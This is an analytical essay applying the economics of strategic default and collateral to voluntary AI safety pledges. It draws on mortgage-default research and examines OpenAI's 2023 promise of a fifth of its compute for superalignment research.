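# Strategic default on voluntary AI safety pledges, and whether collateral deters it

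## Strategic default and collateral: definitions and a simple model

A strategic default occurs when someone who could keep a promise breaks it because keeping it would be worse for them than the expected penalty. The term comes from lending. Suppose a homeowner owes $300,000 on a house now worth $200,000 and earns enough to make every monthly payment. If the lender can take only the house, an owner who stops paying loses the house and a good credit record, but also sheds the $100,000 of debt that selling the house would not cover. Defaulting for that reason is strategic. A neighbor who stops paying after losing a job and running out of money has not defaulted strategically, because they could not have paid.

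Companies that develop advanced AI face a similar decision. Since 2023 many of them have published promises to test their models for severe dangers and to hold back a model whose dangers they cannot contain. Keeping such a promise may mean months of delay while a competitor sells a similar product. A company that breaks it may lose some trust and some staff, but usually no money, because nobody set any aside. A promise with nothing of value behind it is an unsecured pledge. Lenders who doubt a borrower's word ask for collateral, which is something of value that the borrower hands over or ties up in advance and loses if they break the promise. Collateral might work on AI developers too, but only where they break a pledge because they lose little by doing so, and it can do little about a pledge that nobody could have kept.

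### What developers promise

Developers usually make these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on how they will test their models for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, compares twelve of these frameworks, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Nine include conditions for halting a model's release, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve include provisions for changing the policy.

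If-then commitments are at the core of most frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The developer names a capability and a safeguard, and promises to have the safeguard in place if a model reaches the capability, delaying release or development if necessary. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may release the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that help from it. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it can do neither, it should not even keep the model.

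Part of the appeal, as Karnofsky points out, is that people who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can all sign. But this also makes default more likely later, because a developer that thinks the threshold is decades away gives up almost nothing by signing and has to make a sacrifice only when a valuable model gets close to it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Nobody can run the ideal test, which would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, so developers use easier tests. A poor score on an easy test is decent evidence that the model is well short of the threshold, but a good score doesn't show whether the model has reached it, and a developer under commercial pressure has an interest in how that score is interpreted.

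### Five things that look like a broken pledge

A developer that breaks its word for profit can look to outsiders much like one that had no choice, or one that used a right it had reserved. This section distinguishes five cases, using the example of an imaginary pledge to let an outside laboratory test each new model before release.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic default | Breaking a promise one is able to keep, because keeping it costs more than the expected penalty | The laboratory is ready, but the developer releases the model untested to beat a rival by a month |
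| Inability default | Breaking a promise because one lacks the money, time or technology to keep it | No laboratory has a working test for the danger in question |
| Repudiation | Withdrawing a promise before the moment for keeping it has come | The developer deletes the pledge in March, and its next model is due in June |
| Use of an escape clause | Relying on text in the pledge that lets its maker relax it in stated circumstances | The pledge lapses if a rival releases a similar model untested, and a rival has done so |
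| Efficient breach | A breach that leaves everyone together better off than performance would, even after compensation for the injured party | Early release brings gains larger than the cost of the added risk, and the developer pays the people who bear that risk |

The categories overlap at the edges. A developer may delete its pledge in March because it expects to break it in June, and the same calculation then lies behind both acts. For this reason, contract law treats repudiation as a serious matter. Since an 1853 English case about a courier whose employer canceled a tour before it began, the other party to a contract has been able to sue without waiting for the due date, but a company's published policy usually has no other party who could sue.

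An escape clause that names its circumstances is part of the pledge, and anyone who read the pledge could have discounted it accordingly. All twelve frameworks include a general right to revise the policy, but that right names no circumstances and so doesn't excuse any particular breach. Using it to rewrite a pledge that has not yet fallen due is repudiation. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why people would dispute such labels. Someone who backs down needs an excuse, he wrote, and the best one is a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment."

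Efficient breach is the only item in the table that some scholars defend as desirable. Suppose a seller has agreed to deliver a machine for $100 to a buyer who values it at $120, and a second buyer then offers $150. The seller can break the first contract, pay the first buyer the $20 of lost benefit, and keep $130. Nobody is worse off, and the machine goes to the buyer who values it most. Oliver Wendell Holmes laid the groundwork for this idea in 1897, when he described a contractual duty as a prediction that one must pay damages for not performing. Charles Goetz and Robert Scott named it in 1977.

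Moral critics of efficient breach object that a promise gives the other party a right to what was promised. Charles Fried, in *Contract as Promise* (1981), grounded contract in the duty to keep one's word. Daniel Friedmann, in *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989), pointed out that the same logic would let a thief take a neighbor's property and pay for it afterward, and that the seller could have bought a release from the first buyer. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2007 that law that treats breach so lightly is in tension with the moral practice of promising. Defenders reply that no contract covers every contingency, and that the parties would often have agreed in advance to payment instead of performance.

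The dispute over efficient breach matters less for AI safety pledges than it might seem, because even its defenders require compensation for those harmed. A dangerous model exposes the public at large to a risk that nobody has priced and no developer has offered to pay them for. A developer may be right that abandoning a pledge did more good than harm, but without compensation that is a policy argument and does not make the breach efficient in the economists' sense.

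Sorting real cases takes answers to three questions.

1. Could the developer have kept the pledge? The evidence is the money, staff, computing power and technology it had at the time. If it lacked what the pledge required, this was an inability default.
2. Had the pledge fallen due? A date may have passed, or a model may have reached the stated capability. If neither had happened, the withdrawal was a repudiation.
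3. What did breaking it cost? This covers fines and forfeited money, and also departing staff, lost customers and public criticism.

A default looks strategic when the pledge had fallen due, the developer could have kept it, and the developer was better off breaking it. The developer's own explanation is evidence on all three points, though it comes from an interested party.

### The model

The choice fits in one line. A developer that cares only about costs keeps a pledge if

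c ≤ q(F + K) + R

Here c is the cost of keeping the pledge, including sales lost to delay. F is the fine for a breach and K is the collateral. The developer loses F and K only if someone establishes the breach and then imposes the penalty, which happens with probability q. R is the expected loss of trust, staff and customers. It is outside the bracket because employees can resign over a newspaper story, without any formal finding.

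Suppose c = 100, F = 1 and R = 30, in any unit of money, and q = 0.5. With no collateral, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1 + 30 = 30.5. Keeping the pledge costs more than three times that, so the developer defaults. The developer would keep the pledge only if 0.5 × (1 + K) were at least 70, which requires K to be at least 139.

Rearranging gives the smallest sufficient deposit, (c − R)/q − F. If detection weakens and q falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the deposit has to rise from 139 to 279. If competition intensifies and c doubles to 200, with q still at 0.5, it has to rise to 339. A deposit that was large enough when the pledge was made can therefore be far too small when the pledge falls due.

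Mistaken punishments also weaken deterrence. If an arbiter would wrongly punish a compliant developer one time in ten, defaulting raises the probability of punishment only from 0.1 to 0.5, and in the example K has to reach 174 to deter default.

The model leaves out conscience. Some executives will keep a promise because they made it, and the inequality overstates their temptation to default. The model also treats a company as one decision-maker, although the people who signed a pledge may have left by the time it constrains the company.

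### When reputation is enough

For an unsecured pledge with no law behind it, F and K are both zero, so the condition reduces to c ≤ R and only reputation deters default. Economists have studied closely how strong a deterrent reputation can be.

The standard treatment is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They imagined a market with no courts, in which managers place no value on honesty and every customer learns at once of any cheating. A firm promises high quality and can secretly supply low. At the competitive price, the threat of losing all future customers does not keep the firm honest, because a firm that only just covers its costs earns no profit on future sales and so loses nothing when they stop. The firm keeps its word only if it charges enough above cost that the present value of its future profits exceeds the one-time gain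 from cheating. The required premium can be modest. Under their formula, at an interest rate of 5 percent per period, the firm does better by staying honest as long as one period of cheating earns less than 21 times the profit from one period of honest trade.

R counts only the profit that a developer would lose because of the breach, so even a developer that expects large profits for many years may have little at stake. Klein and Leffler's customers discover bad quality by using the product. An AI company's customers cannot tell from using a model whether the developer ran the safety test it promised, and most of the people whom a misused model might hurt are not customers. MacLeod, reviewing the later literature on contracts and reputation, found that how well such mechanisms work depends heavily on the characteristics of the good, and safety seems poorly suited to them. Schelling had already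 noted that one can pledge a reputation only in public, because people must be able to see both the commitment and whether it was kept.

Reputation also deters default less when a party has a short time horizon or can escape its reputation. Lacker (1989), in *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement*, describes a borrower who can move to a place where the old reputation doesn't matter. Similarly, a developer that believes the next two years will decide the whole contest has little reason to protect its reputation for year ten.

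The most damaging argument comes from Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff's *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989), which asks why a country would repay foreign lenders if defaulting would only cut it off from future loans. Countries borrow partly to get through bad years. The paper shows that at some point a country would do better to stop paying, invest the money it owed, and use those savings to buy the same protection against bad years with cash up front. Lenders can foresee this, so they won't lend on reputation alone, and some direct sanction, such as interference with the country's trade, must support the debt. The result depends on the country being able to save and insure on good terms after it defaults, and later economists have challenged that assumption. Its lesson for R is still useful, because a penalty of lost trust is weak if the gains from the breach can buy a substitute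 for what the trust provided. A developer that skips a safeguard and gets the better product to market may win more customers with the product than it loses over the pledge.

### When a fine is enough

In theory, a fine could deter default without collateral. In the example, F = 140 with no collateral deters exactly as well as F = 1 with K = 139, but the larger fine is difficult to collect.

A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the penalty it would owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the basic example of someone with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one because they can't lose more than they have. Such a person takes too little care and takes up dangerous activities too readily. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in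 damage. In the model, F should therefore be the smaller of the fine and the assets left when the fine comes due.

Firms have some control over those assets. Che and Spier described "strategic judgment proofing," in which a firm arranges its debts so that little remains for the people it injures. Their opening example was New York City, where taxi and livery accidents rose 41 percent in the 1990s and many victims who won in court could not collect.

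How much this matters for AI depends on what the penalty is for. The largest developers can pay any fine of ordinary size for breaking a published policy, so if the fine fails to deter them, the reason is more likely to be a small F or a small q. No developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed large numbers of people. A young company that depends on investors' money might be unable to pay even the fine.

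### What collateral adds

Unlike a fine, collateral is paid in advance, so nobody has to collect the money later. If the arrangement is sound, the deposit also survives the developer's insolvency, whereas a fine would become one of many unpaid claims. But the developer loses interest on the deposit for as long as it is locked up, even if it keeps its pledge. If the developer could earn 5 percentage points more on the money elsewhere, a deposit of 139 costs it about 7 a year.

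The developer can put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it under stated conditions. Or it can buy a performance bond, a guarantee that pays a fixed sum if the developer doesn't do what it promised. The bond often comes from an insurer, called a surety. Forfeiture is the loss of collateral after someone has established a breach. The trigger is the event that causes forfeiture, which can be a breach of the pledge or actual harm.

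An AI developer might volunteer to post a deposit because it wants governments to trust its pledge, or rivals to slow down alongside it, and the deposit makes the pledge more credible to them. Schelling argued that a person can gain by giving up freedom of choice if others can see it happen. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so the seller has to believe his refusal. Schelling made the same point about companies. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among their privileges, and without it nobody would lend to a firm or sign a contract with it.

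A developer's willingness to post a deposit is also evidence, though imperfect, that it intends to comply. A developer that intends to comply expects to get its deposit back and lose only the interest, while one that intends to default expects to lose half of 139, on the numbers above. The evidence is imperfect because a developer that is sure its models will never reach the threshold also expects to lose only the interest, whatever it would do if they did reach it.

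*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applies the same device to corrupt officials. An officer can take a bribe and has some chance of being caught. Wages high enough to make dismissal painful will deter the bribe, but they are expensive. The government can recover the expense by charging new officers an entrance fee, which works as a bond. Officers earn the fee back through their pay, but risk losing it if they take bribes. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) uses the older word "hostages" for arrangements of this kind between companies. A retailer that buys equipment useful with only one supplier has given that supplier a hostage, because the equipment loses much of its value if they stop doing business together.

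A medieval hostage case shows two ways collateral can fail. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells the story of John Marshal, who gave King Stephen of England a son as security for a promise and then used the time to prepare for a siege. When the king threatened to kill the boy, Marshal replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated how much the father valued the hostage, and he could not bring himself to kill the boy anyway. In the model, K is the value of the collateral to the developer that posts it, and q is low if the holder will be unwilling to seize it. A government might well be unwilling if it wants its national AI company to win a race.

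The holder may also be open to a deal. In the house example, Schelling noted, the seller can pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. Spreading the bet over many people makes that harder, because somebody has to bring them all into the negotiation. Lacker found that the cost of enforcement is a further obstacle. If going to court costs 10 and the defaulter has only 9 left, the winner would lose 1 by suing, so the defaulter knows nobody will sue. Money already in escrow avoids this problem, as long as the deposit exceeds the cost of proving the breach.

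The wording of the trigger matters a good deal. Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment, because once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would rather not carry it out. He wanted penalties attached to visible acts, even unimportant ones, such as carrying weapons rather than using them. For a safety pledge, that favors a trigger such as "released the model without publishing the test report" over "failed to manage the risk adequately." He also favored dividing a large threat into smaller ones. Losing a tenth of the deposit for each missed step is a more credible threat than losing all of it at the end, and the first forfeiture shows that the holder is willing to enforce the penalty.

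Two of Shavell's findings count against heavy reliance on bonds. First, insurance can make a firm less careful when the insurer cannot monitor it. A utility worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy may skimp on inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk. A bond funded by a surety has the same weakness unless the surety can monitor the developer or recover the loss from it afterward. Second, asset requirements can exclude firms that would operate responsibly. Shavell described a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars in damage but whose expected damage is about $100,000 because accidents are rare. Requiring every operator to have $2 million in assets excludes firms that would willingly cover the $100,000 and run the plant with reasonable care. A large compulsory deposit would similarly exclude small AI developers, while the richest companies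 could post it easily.

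## Mortgages: telling borrowers who cannot pay from those who will not

House prices in the United States fell sharply after 2007, leaving many borrowers "underwater," meaning that they owed more on their mortgage than their house was worth. *The Determinants of Attitudes towards Strategic Default on Mortgages* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011) reports that about 15.2 million mortgages, 32 percent of the total, were underwater by June 2009. In Arizona and Nevada, more than half were.

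That made the crash a natural test of strategic default, but unemployment rose at the same time, and many underwater borrowers also lost the income they needed to pay. A lender sees only that the payment did not arrive, and a borrower who could have paid has good reason to pretend otherwise. Economists have spent more than fifteen years trying to separate borrowers who could not pay from those who chose not to, and their estimates of the strategic share of defaults range from 6 to 70 percent.

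### Most underwater owners kept paying

*Negative Equity and Foreclosure* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2008) used deed records to follow about 100,300 Massachusetts homeowners who were probably underwater at the end of 1991. Over the next three years, 6.4 percent of them lost their homes to foreclosure. That figure is a rough ceiling on the share who walked away by choice, since it also includes people who had run out of money. The ceiling is rough because the deeds did not show how much of each loan the owner had repaid or whether they had refinanced.

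Why would anyone keep paying $300,000 for a house worth $200,000? Foote and colleagues argue that it can be sensible even for an owner with no scruples. Paying now buys a place to live and a chance that the price will recover, and if it doesn't recover, the owner can still default later. In their two-period model the owner does better to stay if this sum is positive:

(rent − payment) + ¾ × (P − M)/(1 + r)

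Here rent is the cost of renting a similar home, payment is the current mortgage payment, and r is the interest rate at which the owner can save or borrow. P − M is the amount by which the later price would exceed the remaining debt in a recovery, which has a probability of three quarters in their illustration. Today's house price and today's debt do not appear.

Suppose rent is $12,000, the payment is $15,000 and P − M is $4,500. For an owner with savings that earn 5 percent, staying is worth $214. For an owner who already borrows on credit cards at 20 percent, staying is worth minus $188. Both are equally far underwater, but only the owner who is short of cash defaults. The line between being unable and being unwilling to pay can be blurred, because the second owner chose to default, but did so under financial pressure.

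### Judging who could have paid

The simplest way to measure strategic default is to ask people about it. Guiso and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American households every quarter from December 2008 to September 2010, asking how many defaulters they knew and how many of those had defaulted although they could afford the payments. The answers implied that 26 percent of defaults were strategic in March 2009 and 35 percent in September 2010. But some of the defaults counted as strategic may not have been, because respondents may not have known about a defaulter's medical bill or lost bonus.

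Credit records offer harder evidence. The credit bureau Experian and the consultancy Oliver Wyman counted a default as strategic if the borrower went straight from fully paid up to 180 days late while staying current on other debts. Guiso and colleagues report that 17 percent of defaults in 2008 were strategic by that test. But people in difficulty also choose which debts to pay. Chan and Haughwout found that homeowners whose equity turns negative put credit cards and car loans ahead of the mortgage, especially if they have a lot of unused credit on their cards. A family running out of money may well keep paying the card it uses to buy groceries, and the test could then count its mortgage default as strategic.

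*Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey that recorded each family's income, spending and mortgage payments to estimate how many defaulters could have paid without cutting other spending below its previous level. About 38 percent could have. Nearly 30 percent would have had to live below subsistence level to pay, and the rest fell in between. The result depends heavily on the test. A 2013 draft by the same team, *Unemployment, Negative Equity, and Strategic Default*, used household assets instead and found that only 13.9 percent of defaulters were both underwater and able to cover one month's payment.

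The 38 percent describes only borrowers who defaulted, but the budget study also covered those who did not. Among borrowers with little or no equity who could afford their payments, Gerardi and colleagues found that nearly 96 percent stayed current. So did 80 percent of the households that could pay only by cutting their spending to subsistence level. A sizable share of defaults can therefore be strategic even though very few people with a motive to default do so.

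### A comparison group brings the estimate down to 6 percent

All these methods try to observe whether a particular borrower could pay, but do it badly. *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) avoids this problem by looking at people who default although their house is worth more than the loan. They would do better to sell the house and keep the difference, so negative equity can't be their reason. Usually they have lost income and cannot sell or borrow fast enough. The fall in their income shows what a default caused by hardship looks like in the data.

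The study linked mortgage records to checking accounts at the bank JPMorgan Chase and compared 52,519 underwater defaults with 86,693 above-water ones between 2008 and 2015. Around the time of default, the monthly income of above-water defaulters had fallen by 92.8 percent of a mortgage payment compared with a year earlier. For underwater defaulters the fall was 87.1 percent. For underwater borrowers in general, most of whom kept paying, it was 0.9 percent. If every underwater default were strategic, the defaulters' income should have looked like that of underwater borrowers in general. If none were, it should have looked like that of the above-water defaulters. The actual figure lies 94 percent of the way toward hardship:

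(87.1 − 0.9)/(92.8 − 0.9) = 0.94

That leaves 6 percent of underwater defaults caused by negative equity alone. Ganong and Noel then used differences between cities in how strongly house prices swing to estimate that being underwater raises the rate of default by 43 percent. This implies that 30 percent of underwater defaults would not have happened if the house had held its value, while the other 70 percent would have happened anyway. Subtracting the 6 percent from the 30 percent leaves 24 percent that required both a setback and negative equity.

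To find out why earlier estimates were so much higher, Ganong and Noel applied the budget test to the survey that Gerardi and colleagues had used. The test classed 39 percent of underwater defaulters as able to pay, but also 37 percent of above-water defaulters. Annual survey data can miss a few bad months, and people underreport what they spend. Studies that relied on local unemployment rates had a similar problem, because a county's average doesn't show who lost a job. When researchers measure hardship poorly, they tend to attribute its effects to negative equity.

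This strong argument makes the higher estimates hard to defend as measures of walking away from a bad investment. But the 6 percent figure is narrower than it may seem, because Ganong and Noel count as a "life event" anything that would make an above-water owner default. They acknowledge that this includes missing payments on purpose to qualify for easier loan terms. Borrowers who do that can keep their promise but break it for gain, so the share could be higher under the broader definition of strategic default that matters for AI pledges.

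### Defaulting to get better terms

There is good evidence that some borrowers deliberately fell behind to get easier terms. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, settled lawsuits by state governments by agreeing to offer easier terms to borrowers who were seriously behind. *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior* (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) compared Countrywide's borrowers with a control group before and after the settlement was announced. Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by 0.54 percentage points, or about 10 percent, relative to the control group.

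The announcement did not make anyone poorer, so the extra defaults must have come from the incentive. The response was largest among people who had seemed least likely to default. According to the 2011 version of the study, these included people with plenty of unused credit on their cards. An excerpt in Econlib's *Incentives Matter* reports that borrowers did not fall behind on credit cards or second mortgages, which the settlement did not cover. This design cannot identify which individuals defaulted strategically, but it does not require measuring anyone's ability to pay.

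The episode illustrates a problem that Foote and colleagues had described in 2008. Suppose 6 of every 100 underwater borrowers will default, each foreclosure costs the lender $80,000, and a loan reduction that prevents default costs $10,000. Offering the reduction to all 100 costs $1 million and saves only $480,000, because 94 of them would have paid anyway. A lender could do better with forbearance, which postpones payments and charges interest on them. People who can pay have little use for it, so those who accept are more likely to be in difficulty. The same reasoning suggests giving someone who says they cannot keep a promise more time to keep it before considering releasing them from it.

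### Why people kept paying

Borrowers who could walk away from their mortgages keep paying partly for moral reasons. In the survey by Guiso and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents said it was wrong to walk away from a mortgage one could afford. Other things equal, people who thought so were 9.9 percentage points less likely to say they would do it. The question was hypothetical, though, and the answers varied with the order of the questions. When the interviewer asked about morality first, 6.2 percent said they would walk away if their home were worth $50,000 less than they owed on it, compared with 10.6 percent when the morality question came second.

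Fear of the lender also played a part, though the law itself seemed to matter little. Some states bar lenders from pursuing a defaulter's other assets, yet respondents everywhere put the chance of pursuit at about 53 percent. People who knew a strategic defaulter thought pursuit less likely and were more willing to default themselves. An earlier version of the paper, *Moral and Social Constraints to Strategic Default on Mortgages* (2009), attributed the spread of default to fading stigma. By 2011 the economists favored another explanation, that people were learning how rarely lenders sued and so lowering their estimate of q in the inequality.

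Economic models long seemed to need a large moral or emotional cost on top of all this. To match the behavior of deeply underwater owners, Ganong and Noel had to assume that default hurt as much as losing 25 percent of lifetime consumption, which is $625,000 for a household that spends $50,000 a year for 50 years. In *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?*, Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues (2025) traced most of this cost to a mistaken assumption about rent. Earlier models let rents fall along with house prices, which made default look attractive because defaulters have to rent. Actual rents stayed roughly flat. Correcting this, and allowing defaulters to move somewhere smaller or buy again after some years, reduced the unexplained cost to 0.7 percent of lifetime consumption, or $17,500 for the same household.

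People often keep paying their mortgages when they owe more than the house is worth, but conscience is only one of the reasons, and perhaps a modest one. Loewenstein and colleagues find that even a household with no moral reluctance to default would have had little to gain from defaulting. They do not rule out that many households feel more reluctance than their model requires.

### How much force collateral loses

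Falling house values weakened the incentive to pay, mostly among borrowers who were already in trouble. Gerardi and colleagues estimated that when a loan rose from 75 to 125 percent of the house's value, the probability of default rose from about 3 to 5 percent for borrowers with plenty of income left after the mortgage payment. For those with little left, it rose from 10 to 17 percent. Ganong and Noel found little purely strategic default until the loan was more than twice the value of the house, and even then it made up only 11 to 13 percent of defaults.

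Riskier borrowers may have been quicker to walk away from their mortgages. In *The Depth of Negative Equity and Mortgage Default Decisions*, Bhutta, Dokko and Shan (2010) studied people in four hard-hit states who had bought in 2006 with no down payment and non-prime loans. Among owners whose negative equity exceeded half the value of the house, they attributed half of defaults to negative equity alone. Their method probably overstates that share, for the reasons Ganong and Noel give, but the direction is the same in both studies.

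A deposit behind an AI pledge similarly becomes a weaker deterrent when the cost of keeping the pledge rises, and a cleanup bond has the same weakness when it is smaller than the cost of the cleanup. More collateral also would not have prevented the 70 percent of underwater defaults that hardship alone explains.

### Where a company differs from a household

Unlike a homeowner, who decides for one household, company directors manage other people's money and owe duties to shareholders. Those shareholders may object if the board gives up revenue to honor an unenforceable promise. A director who thinks it wrong to break the pledge may also think it wrong to make investors pay for keeping it. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, so their boards face less one-sided pressure.

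AI developers also stand to gain far more from defaulting than homeowners do. In the survey by Guiso and colleagues, 8.9 percent of homeowners said they would walk away if they owed $50,000 more than their home was worth, and 23 percent if they owed $100,000 more. The answers also implied that the overall cost of defaulting, including the moral cost, grows more slowly than wealth. Extending this result from mortgages to a product that earns billions is a large extrapolation, but if the pattern held, scruples would count for less against gains of that size.

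A mortgage company knows the day a payment is late and can take the house, but no lender holds a claim on an AI developer's safety pledge.

There are too few AI developers to build a comparison group like Ganong and Noel's. Researchers can still learn from a sudden change in what a developer stands to gain by breaking a pledge, if its resources stay the same, as they did from the Countrywide settlement. Otherwise the main tool is the budget test, applied to the developer's resources. Among homeowners, that test classified more than a third of above-water defaulters as able to pay, although they had no equity motive to default. Ample resources on paper are therefore weak evidence that a developer could have kept its pledge.

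## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety research

Economists had to infer homeowners' ability to pay from surveys and bank records. OpenAI's ability to keep its 2023 promise of computing power is easier to judge, because the company pledged a share of what it already had. It is much harder to establish that OpenAI broke the promise.

### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment to look for ways to control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system much smarter than any human. Developers relied largely on people's ratings of models' answers to train the models to behave, but people could not reliably rate the work of something far smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist,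 would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on a vast scale. That takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute", which comes mainly from specialized chips called GPUs. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the alignment problem.

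The words "to date" meant that OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and none of what it bought later. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Leike said that total included both what OpenAI could already use and what it had ordered, but he gave no number. He also said the compute was for safety research and not necessarily for his team, since another group might be better at running the team's methods at scale. OpenAI had likewise said in its announcement that many teams would contribute.

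Leike took the pledge as a sign that OpenAI was serious. "Nobody forced them to," he told Wiblin. The announcement was also a recruiting notice, so OpenAI could benefit from the promise immediately, before it had to provide most of the computing power.

### Refused requests and resignations

About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI divided up its compute every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

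Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said the team's access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. On this account, OpenAI may have meant the promise when it made it and neglected it after its main advocate lost power. Another source said the problems had existed from the start, which would mean the pledge never had much priority.

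Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he disagreed with the leadership's core priorities and had "reached a breaking point" (CNN, 2024). He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. By late August, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), the company had lost nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person.

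### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also said it had folded the team's researchers into its broader research arm. In these replies, OpenAI and its leaders defended how the company organizes safety research but did not say whether it had supplied the compute.

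In a letter that July (U.S. Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked OpenAI whether and how it would honor the pledge and, if it would not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI was upholding the commitment and that it had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. The next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman restated the promise as allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company." Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much compute OpenAI had delivered.

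Kwon was right that OpenAI had never reserved the compute for a single team. But the 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI had described as additional to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safe. Leike made the same distinction in his interview with Wiblin. Under a pledge that covers all safety efforts, OpenAI can count spending it had originally excluded. Altman's version also omitted the words "secured to date." Read literally, his version is a far larger pledge than the original.

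### Was it a strategic default?

OpenAI had the means to keep this pledge, since it had promised a fifth of the compute it had already secured. Giving that share to alignment would have left less for training new models and serving customers, but OpenAI could still have done it. Some of the chips were still on order, so late deliveries could have excused a slow start, but Kwon and Altman did not offer that explanation.

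A better excuse would be that the researchers could not yet have made good use of so much compute. Leike told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale. That would justify a small allocation at first, but it does not explain why managers turned down the team's requests. Some of those requests may have been weak, though nobody outside the company can check.

The weakest point in the case against OpenAI is whether the pledge had come due. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI set no interim amounts. In May 2024 it could have said that most of the compute would come later, and in December 2026 it still can. This reading has some support, because Leike expected to spend most heavily once an automated researcher existed. But the team needed compute in its first year to build one, and compute that arrived in the last few months would do little for a project due to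 finish then.

Closing the team did not in itself break the pledge, since other teams could have used the compute. The 2024 rewording looks more like a partial repudiation. It loosened the promise before the deadline, although OpenAI presented the new wording as what it had meant all along.

OpenAI forfeited no money, whatever it did with the compute, because F and K were both zero. It did lose staff and some public trust. The departures are hard to attribute to the pledge alone, since Leike complained about much more than compute and Sutskever had helped to fire the chief executive. They also mainly hurt research that the company was already keeping short of compute, so they may have done little to deter managers who cared more about products.

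OpenAI had put up no collateral for its promise, but the people best placed to report a breach risked losing their own shares if they spoke out. Exit agreements allowed the company to take back vested shares from departing employees who criticized it. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their shares or both. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was fixing its paperwork.

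This evidence supports a suspicion that OpenAI defaulted strategically, but does not establish it. OpenAI had the compute and a commercial reason to use it elsewhere, and several insiders say it did. But none of them could identify an amount that OpenAI owed by a particular date.

### A promise that outsiders could not measure

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. The source described three possible schedules, under which the company would have owed very different amounts. The table shows how much it would have owed by the time Leike resigned, a little over ten months after the July 2023 pledge, if the compute it had secured by the date of the pledge could do 100 units of work a year.

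| Reading of the pledge | Units owed by mid-May 2024 | Units owed over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the base every year | About 17 | 80 |
| 5 percent of the base every year | About 4 | 20 |
| 1 percent a year for three years, then 17 percent | Just under 1 | 20 |

A team that received 5 units would have had less than a third of the promised amount under the first reading and more than the promised amount under the other two. Kahn reported that the team got far less than 20 percent but did not give the amount. The evidence therefore counts heavily against OpenAI under the first reading and is largely inconclusive under the others. It also covers only one team, and OpenAI's announcement did not list the other work that would count toward the pledge.

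The missing base figure matters more as the company grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of chips, estimated that OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the compute running in July 2023 would have been 2.2 percent of the company's total after two years and 0.7 percent after three. The true shares would be somewhat higher, because the pledge also covered chips on order.

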